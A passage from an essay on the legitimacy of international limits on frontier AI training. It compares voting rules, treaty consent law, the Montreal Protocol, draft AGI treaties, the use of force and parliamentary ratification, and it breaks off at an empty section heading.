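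The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries founded Intelsat in 1964. Each member's votes were proportional to its expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which helped the United States because of its calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the agreement guaranteed it at least 50.5% permanently.

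On ordinary questions, the United States had all the power in Banzhaf's sense. But 14 kinds of important decision required another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block these decisions indefinitely. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

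The founders had also promised to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and created an assembly in which each country had one vote.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes weighted voting in a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project, and countries that didn't stop such training would lose AI-related trade. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the votes. Eight other founders (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15%, other members could buy 23%, and 10%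 would go to countries in good standing.

With 52% of the votes, the United States would again decide every ordinary question alone. Major decisions, such as what values to build into the AI and when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders. The United States and the other eight founders would together have barely enough votes, at 67%. If one of them refused, the rest would normally need votes from outside the group. The smaller founders would have real influence, but only over decisions listed as major, so a dispute about what belongs on that list could matter more than the percentages.

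The nine founders have about 9% of the world's people, and Forethought concedes that the group is unrepresentative and "unjust to most of the world's population". It defends the plan as perhaps the only feasible alternative to American control, because the United States would be unlikely to join a project it couldn't mostly run. That may be true, and it would be a good reason for Canada to sign, but it doesn't give the project any authority over people outside the founding group, such as a researcher in Lagos.

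Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues for weighted votes partly on grounds of fairness. It says that with one vote per country, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States, though among UN members the number of such countries is closer to 60. It also argues that the weights should be fixed, because a country could otherwise gain votes by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. But it acknowledges that fixed weights could end up badly out of line with population.

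It also argues that including everyone matters less than it seems, because going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion is a gain of only one. This may be a fair way to estimate the diversity of moral views in a government, but it is a very odd measure of authorization, because it treats the exclusion of more than seven billion people as a minor detail.

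The promise to renegotiate is also weaker for AGI than it was for satellites. Intelsat's other members had something to bargain with in 1969, since a global system needed ground stations on their territory. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the permanent arrangements can wait until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever is sooner. By then, on Forethought's own account, whoever controls the project could be strong enough to ignore everyone else. The plan's safeguards are kill switches in the data centres that all the founders can use, and encrypted models that can be unlocked only if two thirds of the founders act together. These would probably protect the smaller founders better than their votes would.

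### States without frontier AI

Weighting votes by stake requires deciding what counts as a stake. Intelsat used telephone traffic, and for AI the obvious equivalent is computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about three quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters. With votes weighted this way, the United States could control the cap by simple majority, and the cap would mainly restrict American firms. A country with no data centres also has a stake, because a dangerous model could harm its people and a delayed medicine could shorten their lives.

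These countries have had little part in AI governance so far. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the UN counts 118 states missing from the seven main initiatives. Cuba told the Second Committee in November that developing countries needed a meaningful role in setting the rules.

Forethought's plan sets aside 10% of the equity for countries in good standing, half of it divided equally between countries and half by population. If every country outside the founding group qualified, India would get about 1%. But a seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment, so most of these countries would receive money but no board seat.

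The International Atomic Energy Agency's board has 35 members with one vote each. The outgoing board designates 13 of them, choosing the countries most advanced in nuclear technology while ensuring that every region is represented. The full membership elects the other 22, with seats reserved for each region. An AI authority could easily copy this design, which would guarantee seats for the leading AI countries without letting them pass anything by themselves.

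The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, offers another model. Its members try to reach consensus on tighter limits before they vote. If they couldn't, the original text required the support of two thirds of the members voting, and those members had to account for at least half of the consumption of the chemicals. This vote by stake favoured the industrial countries, which used most of the chemicals. In 1990 members replaced the consumption test, and a decision now needs two thirds overall, a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. For AI, the two groups could be the states that host large training clusters and the states that don't. Neither group could then impose a cap on the other, although a few very small host states might have as much say in their group as the United States or China.

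### What happens when the council can't agree

Every extra majority required makes the cap harder to change. Because algorithms keep improving, a fixed cap allows more dangerous AI systems every year, so a state that wants looser limits can get them just by blocking votes to lower the cap. Under a rule like the IMF's 85% majority, a single large member could do that indefinitely.

The treaty could reverse this by scheduling the cap to fall by a fixed percentage each year unless the council voted to stop it. States that feared the danger would then have the advantage in a deadlock, and those waiting for new medicines would have to build a coalition to stop the reductions. Governments would also know more about what they were agreeing to when they ratified. But someone would have to choose the percentage years in advance, and if algorithms improved more slowly than expected, a minority could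 keep the cap falling long after most members thought it was low enough.

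## Whether rules can bind states that never agreed to them

A council's decisions bind only the states that have joined, however it counts its votes. Suppose the model treaty has 150 members, and a company in a state outside it starts a training run far above the cap. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that is not a party without that state's consent. The company's government has therefore not broken the treaty, even if the run endangers everyone in the member states.

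The Convention treats burdens and benefits differently. Under Article 35, a third state takes on an obligation only if the parties intended this and the state accepts in writing. Under Article 36, it can gain a right by saying nothing, because the law presumes that it agrees. If the model treaty promised every country cheap access to licensed medical models, a state outside the treaty could claim that access without signing anything, but the cap would not bind it unless it accepted the cap in writing.

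There are several ways round this rule, though most of them still depend on consent of some kind.

### Custom and the persistent objector

Article 38 allows a treaty's rule to bind outsiders once it has become custom, which happens only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the North Sea bed using a rule from a 1958 convention, which West Germany had signed but not ratified. In 1969 the International Court of Justice found for West Germany. It held that a treaty rule can become custom within a few years, but only if states have followed it extensively and almost uniformly, including the states whose interests it especially affects.

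For a cap on AI, the specially affected states are those with large training clusters. If the United States stayed outside and its companies kept training bigger models, compliance by a hundred countries without such clusters would prove little. Those countries don't exceed the cap because they lack the computing power to do so, so their compliance isn't evidence of what they think the law requires.

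A state can also exempt itself from a new custom by objecting openly and consistently while the custom is forming. When Britain argued in 1951 that a ten-mile limit applied to Norway's bays, the International Court of Justice held that the limit was not a general rule, and that it would not have applied to Norway anyway because Norway had always opposed it. This "persistent objector" exception gives consent only a small role in custom, since a state that says nothing is bound, and a state that becomes independent later inherits customs it never had a chance to oppose.

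An existing rule of customary law may matter more for AI than any future one. It requires states to take reasonable care that activities under their control don't cause significant environmental damage elsewhere. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that this duty covers greenhouse gas emissions and binds states outside the climate treaties. Such a state may be able to meet the duty by cooperating as fully as the treaty members do. If it doesn't cooperate, it has the full burden of showing that its own policies are good enough.

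A government outside the model treaty might have a duty to check a dangerous training run on its territory, by analogy with a duty that judges have developed mainly for pollution. No court has extended that duty to training runs. It would also require care rather than compliance with a particular limit, so a government that tested models thoroughly might satisfy it while letting companies exceed the treaty's cap.

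A state cannot exempt itself from a peremptory norm by persistently objecting to it. Peremptory norms are the small group of rules from which no state may depart, such as the bans on genocide, slavery and aggressive war. The International Law Commission concluded in 2022 that such a norm needs the acceptance of a very large and representative majority of states, but not all of them. A FLOP limit that a council revises every few years is a poor candidate. States might accept a peremptory ban on deliberately building a system to wipe out humanity, but that ban would not cover developers who sincerely expect their models to be safe.

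### Laws made by the Security Council

Every UN member has agreed, in Article 25 of the Charter, to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Until 2001 the Council mostly used this power to respond to particular conflicts. On 28 September 2001, after the 11 September attacks, it adopted Resolution 1373, which ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. Several of these duties came from a 1999 convention that only four states had ratified.

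Resolution 1540, which followed in 2004, requires all states to have laws that stop terrorists and other private groups from getting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This time the Security Council held an open debate before voting. India, which has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, objected to taking on obligations from treaties it had not accepted. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously but let each state decide what laws would be appropriate.

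A resolution on AI could use the same method to require every government to license large training runs, if the Council found that unlicensed runs threatened international peace. States consented to this by joining the UN, but the governments that wrote the Charter in 1945 were thinking mainly of a body that would respond to wars, and the older and more general a promise is, the weaker it is as evidence of what anyone agreed to. The veto also means the Council could impose licensing on India or Brazil but not on the United States or China.

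### The Montreal Protocol

A treaty can bind a state to a rule it voted against, provided the state accepted the voting procedure when it joined. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Many treaties have regular meetings of their members, which *Collective Decision Making in International Governance* describes as essentially "international legislatures".

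The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals gives the meeting of its parties the unusual power to bind parties that vote against a decision. The meeting can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers through an "adjustment", which binds every party six months after the official notice. A party can't opt out of an adjustment, although it can leave the treaty after a waiting period. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

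Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol changed what governments had agreed to. The 1987 text required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals it covered, by the end of the century. An adjustment in 1990 required a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the date to 1996. Members have made these decisions by consensus, so the protocol's power to bind an outvoted party remains untested. But a government that knows it can lose a vote has less to gain from holding out.

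The model treaty could use the same division. The council could change the cap by vote, but extending the treaty to a new subject, such as limits on running existing models or on publishing research, would require new ratification. A parliament that approved the treaty would then know that the council could change only the cap, though not what the future cap would be.

The Protocol also restricted trade with states that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993, and they later restricted trade in refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs. This kept manufacturers from avoiding the limits by moving to a country outside the treaty. South Korea, which exported many such products, joined in 1992. But members could still trade with a non-party if they found that it fully complied with the limits and it supplied the data to prove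 it, so a state could avoid the trade ban without joining.

Money also helped bring states into the Montreal Protocol. China and India refused to join at first, because industrial countries had caused most of the damage and substitutes were expensive. In 1990 the members set up a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the fund and how much to the trade ban. Companies also had substitutes to sell, which made the bargain cheaper than a cap on AI is likely to be.

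### Pressure to join and a duty to obey

The trade ban gave South Korea a strong reason to join the Montreal Protocol but no duty to obey it before joining. Governments are normally free to stop trading with each other unless they have agreed not to. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the customary rule against intervention. The model treaty's council could therefore cut off chip supplies to a non-member state without claiming authority over it, as long as members' trade agreements allowed this.

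Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, uses a polluted river to explain why it matters whether a rule binds a state. If no rule forbids the upstream country from polluting, the downstream country can still try to bribe, shame or threaten it into stopping. But the upstream country has the stronger bargaining position, because it can legally keep polluting until it agrees to stop. Similarly, a state outside the model treaty can ask to be paid for giving up large training runs, as China and India did over CFCs, but it could not do so if it had a legal duty to respect the cap.

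Whether a state is bound by a cap also affects how members may respond when it exceeds that cap. When one state breaches a duty to another, the injured state can take countermeasures, acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty between them. Members could not justify countermeasures against an outsider merely because it exceeded a cap it had never accepted.

Pressure is also less reliable than a duty that a government takes seriously. A country that complies with the cap only to get chips has no reason to keep complying once it can make its own. Guzman notes that developing countries accepted strict rules on patents and copyright because they could not otherwise join the World Trade Organization, and that compliance with those rules has been a major issue ever since.

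### Whether a state may refuse

Suppose two elected governments refuse to join the model treaty, and each has a company that could train above the cap. One, the sceptic, has studied the evidence and thinks the danger is small. The other, the latecomer, accepts that the danger is real but thinks the terms are unfair, because they would protect the lead of companies that already have powerful models and offer nothing to anyone else.

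Guzman argues that international law gives both governments too much protection. If every affected state has to consent, only rules that benefit all of them can pass. The consent requirement therefore blocks many rules that would help most states a great deal and harm a few. This is especially damaging for global public goods, such as a stable climate, which benefit everyone, including those who did nothing to produce them. Guzman proposes a modest remedy, which is for states to rely more on soft law. These are standards from international organizations and tribunals that are not strictly binding but that governments are increasingly expected to follow.

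This argument works better against the sceptic than against the latecomer. If the cap would prevent a disaster, the sceptic's mistake puts other people in serious danger. The latecomer objects to how members have divided the burdens, and a large total benefit doesn't answer that objection. The latecomer's power to refuse may also be the only reason the others would offer it better terms.

*The Decay of Consent* (Krisch, 2014) examines how states have dealt with climate change, terrorist financing and international competition law. It finds that international law has kept much of its consensual character, but that governments increasingly bypass it by acting alone or through informal arrangements, which are often more hierarchical. This is a problem for anyone who defends consent as a protection for weak states, because a small country may keep its right to refuse a treaty while a few powerful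 governments settle the matter without it.

Christiano takes a position between these views, allowing states to decline a plan in good faith but not to shirk aims they all have a duty to pursue. A government that refuses must have an adequate reason, such as a reasonable belief that the treaty won't work or distributes its burdens unfairly. If it doesn't, other states may pressure it. The sceptic's reason is adequate if its experts reached their view honestly, but not if they reached it because the country's largest AI company was paying them. The latecomer has a good reason if the terms really are unfair, but it must keep negotiating and can't use the complaint as an excuse to build whatever it wants. The difficulty is that somebody has to judge these reasons, and the treaty's members are the states most likely to do so.

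David Estlund goes further in *Democratic Authority* (2008). After a plane crash, a flight attendant trying to help the injured tells an unhurt passenger to follow instructions, and the passenger refuses. Estlund thinks the passenger is under the attendant's authority anyway, because refusing was wrong, and he calls this normative consent. We already accept that consent given under threat can be void, so he asks why a refusal should always count, however wrong it is.

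One reply is that a refusal usually counts even when it is wrong. If I ought to promise to drive a sick neighbour to hospital and I don't, I have behaved badly, but I haven't promised. Perhaps the passenger has a duty to help people who are badly hurt, and the attendant knows how. That duty would then be enough to explain why the passenger should follow the attendant's instructions, without any imaginary consent.

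Even if Estlund is right, his argument covers fewer refusals than it seems. The latecomer's refusal is wrongful only if the unfairness is minor compared with the danger, as when a passenger won't help because someone else has a lighter load. The sceptic is a harder case, because it isn't obvious that a refusal is void when a passenger honestly and reasonably, but mistakenly, believes that nobody is hurt. Estlund's example is persuasive partly because everyone can see the injured people, whereas experts still disagree about how dangerous a training run is.

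The legal philosopher Matthew Lister defended consent in "The Legitimating Role of Consent in International Law" (2011). Hume's objection to consent as a basis for national government applies less to states, which expressly agree to treaties and often refuse them. Lister therefore thinks consent can justify much of international law even if it can't justify a national government. On this view, both refusals are valid. But Lister moves quickly from the consent of states to the consent of their people, and a state's choice reflects its people's wishes only as well as its government does.

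Samantha Besson's defence avoids that problem because it is about democratic states. People in different countries reasonably disagree about what international law should require, and they have no world legislature in which to settle the matter as equals. Letting each democracy refuse gives its people an equal voice. The sceptic and the latecomer are both elected, so Besson's argument protects both, as long as their disagreement is reasonable. It gives much less protection to a general who refuses the treaty, because if he can't consent on the people's behalf, he can't refuse on their behalf either.

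This means that other countries wrong the general's subjects less by overriding the general's refusal than they would wrong the sceptic's voters by overriding the voters' own refusal. Nobody has asked the general's subjects, though, so they haven't agreed to the cap.

Refusing the treaty doesn't free either state from every obligation. Lefkowitz argues that states must accept common laws only where justice requires them, and includes rules on cross-border pollution among these. If a training run could kill people abroad, the developer's government has a duty to protect them whether or not it likes the treaty. But it doesn't follow that the government must accept this particular council and cap. The sceptic could let foreign experts examine its evidence and its largest runs. The latecomer could stay below the cap for a fixed period while it negotiates, and the members could compensate it for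 the delay. These duties are weaker than membership but much easier to justify to people who haven't agreed to join.

### What one draft treaty asks of outsiders

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for dealing with holdouts. It is a full draft treaty with commentary, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research organization that wants to stop the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI). The draft defines ASI as AI with enough superhuman ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

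It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the usual threshold for extra scrutiny in 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

Most members would have little say. The Executive Council would start with only the United States and China, which could amend the treaty for everyone if they both agreed. Other members could only make recommendations. Canada would have a vote on the model treaty's council, even if it often lost, but under this draft it would have one only if the two founders let it onto the Council. Canada could leave on a year's notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, but it would first have to give up or destroy its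 large clusters and chip-making equipment.

A state that never joined would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members would also need permission to sell it other advanced chips, a category that includes the processors in phones and laptops. The draft encourages members to help detect dangerous AI work in non-member countries. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member states over the internet, although the commentary mentions banning that too.

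These rules are stricter than the Montreal Protocol's, because a state can't avoid them just by respecting the limits. Scher and colleagues' reason is that nobody can tell what an uninspected chip is doing. But their own commentary suggests a better approach for AI, similar to the separate arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the NPT. If Taiwan could keep its chips by accepting inspectors without joining, the latecomer could too.

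If sanctions failed, the draft would permit "Protective Actions" against both members and non-members as a last resort. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A state taking them would need credible evidence that someone was developing ASI or was about to. It would have to limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and stop when the threat ended. The Council would review the action afterwards.

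The evidence requirement is weaker than it looks, because the draft presumes that any unauthorized training above its limits is an attempt to build ASI. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as much computation as the draft allows. The draft also refers to non-members acting "in violation of" its articles, but a state that never joined can't violate them. Its actions could still be very dangerous, and members would have to justify their response by that danger.

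Other proposals rely less on formal rules. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that rival states would sabotage any project that threatened to give one of them a decisive advantage, and recommended making the risk of sabotage clear in advance to deter such projects. This approach doesn't require states to consent, but it also gives them no duty to stop, since each state stops because it expects the others to attack.

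### A deal between two governments

The United States and China might agree on limits for their own companies and then impose them on other states by controlling the chip supply. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that export controls help with inspections by concentrating chips in fewer places, so fewer governments have to take part. They also suggest that a large enough American lead, protected by export controls and very good cybersecurity, could make international cooperation unnecessary for a while.

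Such a deal would be much easier to negotiate than a treaty among 150 states, and no small country could block it. The later draft treaty gives a less optimistic estimate of how long the deal would work unless the two governments also stopped everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer did. They think a determined coalition led by the two countries could bring other developers in or "sufficiently suppress" them.

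The two governments could not do this entirely alone. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and a Dutch one, ASML, is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make them. South Korean firms produce much of the memory. The United States already applies some of its export rules to foreign goods made with American technology, so it can put a lot of pressure on these suppliers. But unlike most countries, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would have something to bargain with.

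The deal would create no legal duty for India or Nigeria, so their companies could lawfully train above the limit if they somehow got the chips. But it would still determine what people there could build, and they would have no seat on a council, no tribunal and no treaty text to appeal to. Only one of the two governments is elected, and it represents about 4% of the world's people. The deal would therefore be a worse form of authorization for a worldwide limit than any of the treaties discussed so far.

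A deal between two governments to limit large training runs through chip controls may be better than having no limit. If the runs are as dangerous as the two governments would have to believe to make such a deal, people in Lagos gain from it even though nobody consulted them. But the same controls would let the two governments keep others poor and dependent, and outsiders couldn't tell which purpose came first. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also gives a few states special status, but its other members ratified it, and in return they received promises of disarmament and help with civilian nuclear power. Many complain that the nuclear powers haven't kept the promise to disarm.

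Some conditions would make the two-power deal easier to defend. The two governments could sell chips to any country that accepted the same limits and inspections, whether or not it supported their politics. They could apply the limits to their own military laboratories, since otherwise they would be keeping technology they had called too dangerous for anyone to have. They could also let the limits lapse on a set date unless a wider treaty had replaced them. These conditions would give other countries some evidence that the purpose was safety, though they would not amount to consent.

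### When force might be justified

The UN Charter forbids a state from using force against another state without that state's consent, with two accepted exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force in response to a threat to peace, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The institute's draft relies on Article 51 and argues that ASI threatens people so quickly and on such a scale that self-defence may have to be pre-emptive.

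Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. The usual test comes from the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote in the 1840s that the need must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time to deliberate. A training run doesn't fit this test easily. It isn't an armed attack, its developers usually don't intend to harm anyone, and whether it will produce a dangerous system is uncertain until late in the process or even afterwards.

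Past practice is mixed. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Israel said would have been used to make weapons. Scher and colleagues cite more recent cases in which governments used force to stop a technology, including the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, though many international lawyers thought those strikes were illegal. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has long opposed any reinterpretation of Article 51. In 2004 a UN panel of former ministers and officials advised governments to bring non-imminent threats to the Security Council, warning that allowing one state to act preventively on its own would mean allowing every state to do so.

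The moral case is less restricted by precedent. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. With more than eight billion people alive, that amounts to over 800 million expected deaths. Almost any bombing looks proportionate compared with that number, so the calculation needs care. No single training run carries the whole risk, estimates of that risk differ enormously, and a strike on a nuclear-armed country could itself kill hundreds of millions. Any government could also produce a frightening estimate about a rival's data centre.

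Force would be easiest to defend if specific evidence, which independent experts had been able to check, showed that a particular training run was likely to cause mass deaths, if the run could be stopped with few casualties, and if there was no time to try anything else. The justification would then be to defend the people in danger, and it would be equally strong against a state that had signed the treaty and broken it. Refusing to sign would not be a reason to attack.

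Neither the sceptic nor the latecomer meets that description just by staying out. Before members could call force a last resort, they would have to show the sceptic their evidence and ask to inspect its largest training runs, and offer the latecomer fair terms, including payment.

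## What parliamentary ratification adds to a government's signature

The sceptic and the latecomer both have elected governments, but in either country a few ministers could decide whether to join the model treaty. If parliament also has to approve, the decision also involves representatives of people who voted against the government. The opposition can question ministers in public, and people who dislike the cap have time to organize against it. A vote in parliament is therefore better evidence of popular authorization than a signature alone, though how much better depends on who sits in the parliament and what it can refuse.

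Legislatures normally vote after the government has signed a treaty and before it ratifies. By then the text is fixed, so a member who thinks the cap is too low can't amend it unless every other country agrees. Some treaties let a state attach a reservation, which excludes or modifies a provision for that state, but the model treaty would probably forbid reservations to the cap. Parliament has more freedom over the domestic statute that puts the treaty into effect. It can set the penalties, for example, and decide how firms appeal to the courts. Parliament has more influence if it considers the statute before ratification, since rejecting the statute afterwards would put the country in breach of the treaty.

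### Four ways to approve the same treaty

| Country | What happens before ratification | How the legislature can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Two thirds of the senators present must consent | More than a third vote no, or the Senate never votes |
| United Kingdom | The government lays the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days | The House of Commons votes against it, and does so again each time the government persists |
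| Germany | The Bundestag passes a law approving the treaty, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, takes part | The bill fails to win a majority |
| China | The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress votes on the treaty | The treaty fails to win a majority of the committee's members |

The United States is very unusual in requiring a legislative supermajority for treaties. In *Treaties' End*, Hathaway (2008) compared the constitutions of nearly every country and found only five others with this requirement: Algeria, Burundi, Iraq, Micronesia and the Philippines. In 124 countries the voting threshold is the same as for ordinary laws. Because each American state has two senators whatever its size, senators representing about 8% of the population can block a treaty. They may not have to vote against it, since the Senate can leave a treaty waiting indefinitely. In 2008,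 48 treaties were waiting, one of them since 1949.

Britain can ratify a treaty without any debate or vote in Parliament. If the House of Commons objects within 21 sitting days, the government can give its reasons and start another 21 days, but the Commons can object again, so in principle it can block a treaty forever. It did not use this power in the first decade after Parliament created it in 2010. The House of Lords can only delay a treaty. In January 2024 it voted that the government should not yet ratify an asylum treaty with Rwanda, and the government ratified it three months later. Canada's government also gives its parliament 21 sitting days to look at a treaty, but only as a matter of policy. In both countries, a treaty doesn't change domestic law by itself, so an international cap on AI development would bind a firm in Toronto only after Canada's Parliament had passed a statute.

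Germany's constitution requires a law approving any treaty that concerns matters of federal legislation, as the model treaty would. The Bundestag must vote on the treaty but can't amend it, and the Constitutional Court can stop ratification if the approving law is unconstitutional.

A vote in the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress might reveal disagreement among officials, but it would not show what the public wants. Chinese voters directly elect only the lowest local congresses, each level elects the one above, and the Communist Party controls who can stand. The committee, which has about 170 members, approved China's entry into the World Trade Organization in August 2000, more than a year before negotiators had finished the terms.

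If all four countries ratified the model treaty, the depositary would receive four documents with the same legal effect. Germany's would follow a recorded vote by freely elected representatives, while Britain's might show only that the Commons had not objected in time. China's would show that the country's leadership approved, which China's signature had already shown.

### Agreements that skip the vote

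An American president can also bind the country through an executive agreement, which does not need approval from two thirds of the Senate. Sometimes both houses of Congress approve the finished text by majority vote, as they did with the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993. Far more often, Congress has authorized agreements on a subject in advance, perhaps decades earlier, and never votes on the specific agreement. An earlier treaty can also authorize an agreement, and for some subjects the president's constitutional powers are sufficient. Hathaway counted 2,744 executive agreements between 1980 and 2000, against 372 treaties.

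Hathaway thinks nearly all treaties should instead go to both houses of Congress for approval after negotiation. This would include the House of Representatives, whose seats are allocated by population. It would also make it harder for a small minority to block an agreement, though by less than it may seem, because opponents in the Senate can usually delay an ordinary bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. A supermajority may also be justified when a commitment is hard to reverse. Hathaway answers that Congress can undo a treaty with a later statute. But that changes only American law, and the United States would still owe the other members compliance with the cap.

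Nobody outside government knew much about the legal basis of most executive agreements until Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020), in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, obtained 5,689 memos through a lawsuit. The State Department had sent them to Congress with the agreements it reported between 1989 and 2017. Each memo cites the president's authority for the agreement. Over two years, a team of researchers read the cited laws and sorted them by whether they gave the president power to conclude agreements:

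- 44% of the memos cited a law or treaty that expressly gave such power.
- 32% cited something weaker, such as permission to negotiate or to run a programme with foreign countries.
- 17% cited laws that gave no such power, though most of these also cited the Constitution.
- 7% cited only the Constitution.

These figures show that Congress often received a poor explanation of why its vote was unnecessary. They don't show that 17% of the agreements were unlawful, because the president may have had constitutional power to make them, or officials may have cited the wrong law. Congress also had little time to examine the explanations, and none of the former congressional staff whom Hathaway and colleagues interviewed had ever checked whether a cited law supported the agreement. The public knew even less, since the government's database contained only 31% of the agreements.

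Since 2023 the State Department has also had to report significant nonbinding deals to Congress. *International Commitments* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the department reported 90 of 311 agreements and nonbinding instruments late between October 2023 and March 2025. One reached Congress about five months after officials concluded it. The Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* points out that Congress learns of a commitment only after the executive has made it, so even prompt reporting isn't consent. The reporting law also exempts nonbinding deals made under defence or intelligence powers, and the Defense Department has identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements.

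Most executive agreements deal with routine matters, such as exchanges of radar data, and a legislature could not sensibly debate every one. A cap on AI training is a much bigger commitment. It would need new criminal or civil penalties, so a president could hardly put it into effect without Congress. But the president already has wide powers over exports, so an understanding between the United States and China to restrict chip sales to all other countries might need no new law, and even Americans might then get no vote on it.

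### How a strict rule changes the bargain

The approval rule also affects what negotiators can agree on. Putnam (1988) described diplomacy as a game that leaders play at two tables. At one they bargain with foreign governments, and at the other with the parties, officials and interest groups whose support they need at home. A country's "win-set" is the set of all deals that could win approval at home. Two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

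Suppose the United States and China are negotiating the cap, measured in units of 10²⁶ FLOP. China wants a low cap because American companies have more chips, but it would accept anything up to 10. American senators want a higher cap. A cap of at least 4 would win 51 votes in the Senate, but only a cap of at least 8 would win 67. The two countries could agree on any cap from 4 to 10 if the Senate decided by simple majority, but the two-thirds rule limits them to a cap from 8 to 10.

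The two-thirds rule makes agreement harder but strengthens the American negotiator. Under a simple majority, China could hold out for a cap of 4. Under the two-thirds rule, the negotiator can truthfully say that the Senate will reject anything below 8, and China is better off accepting 8 than having no treaty. Hathaway (2009), in *Presidential Power over International Law*, likewise argued that an unconstrained negotiator can be weaker. The advantage disappears if the constraint is too tight, because if winning 67 senators required a cap of 12, no cap would satisfy both countries.

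A narrow win-set also makes a country's promises less reliable. Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a leader makes a sincere promise but can't get it approved. After a round of trade talks in the 1960s, for example, Congress refused to abolish a customs rule that American negotiators had agreed to give up. China might therefore be reluctant to close any training clusters until the Senate had voted.

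Ratification in Putnam's sense need not be democratic. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a treaty that limited navies. If Chinese generals could block a limit on AI development, they would strengthen China's negotiators just as the Senate strengthens American ones. Difficulty in getting a treaty approved at home is therefore evidence that somebody there can block it, but that person or group may not represent the public.

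### Changes to the cap after the vote

If a parliament approves the model treaty and the council lowers the cap tenfold five years later, members of the parliament may have authorized a limit they would have rejected.

Domestic law often lets a government agree to later decisions under a treaty without another parliamentary vote. Britain's 21-day procedure doesn't cover such decisions unless they amend or replace the treaty. In 2001 Germany's Constitutional Court let the government agree to a new NATO strategy without asking the Bundestag, because the strategy stayed within the programme that the Bundestag had approved when Germany joined. The court was stricter about the EU in 2009, when it held that Germany's representative could not agree to certain treaty changes under simplified procedures until the legislature had passed a law approving them.

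American courts might refuse to enforce a new cap. After the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty's members made decisions about exemptions for a pesticide. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that these decisions were not law that American judges could enforce, partly because it doubted that Congress could hand lawmaking to an international body. If a court treated the AI council's decisions the same way, a lower cap would bind the United States internationally, but a company in California could ignore it until Congress or a regulator acted.

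Parliaments could keep more control by telling their delegates how to vote. Danish ministers already need a mandate from a parliamentary committee before they agree to important EU laws. Such instructions would give Canadians more say over Canada's vote, but other members could still outvote Canada. They would also make compromise harder, because each delegate would be free to accept a narrower range of agreements.

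A better safeguard would be for parliaments to approve a range of caps. The treaty could let the council set the cap anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and require new ratification for any cap outside that range. Each parliament would then know the strictest cap it was accepting. The risk is that algorithms improve so much that runs below 10²⁵ FLOP become dangerous, and the council has to wait for dozens of parliaments to ratify a lower cap while developers continue those runs.

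### Leaving without a vote

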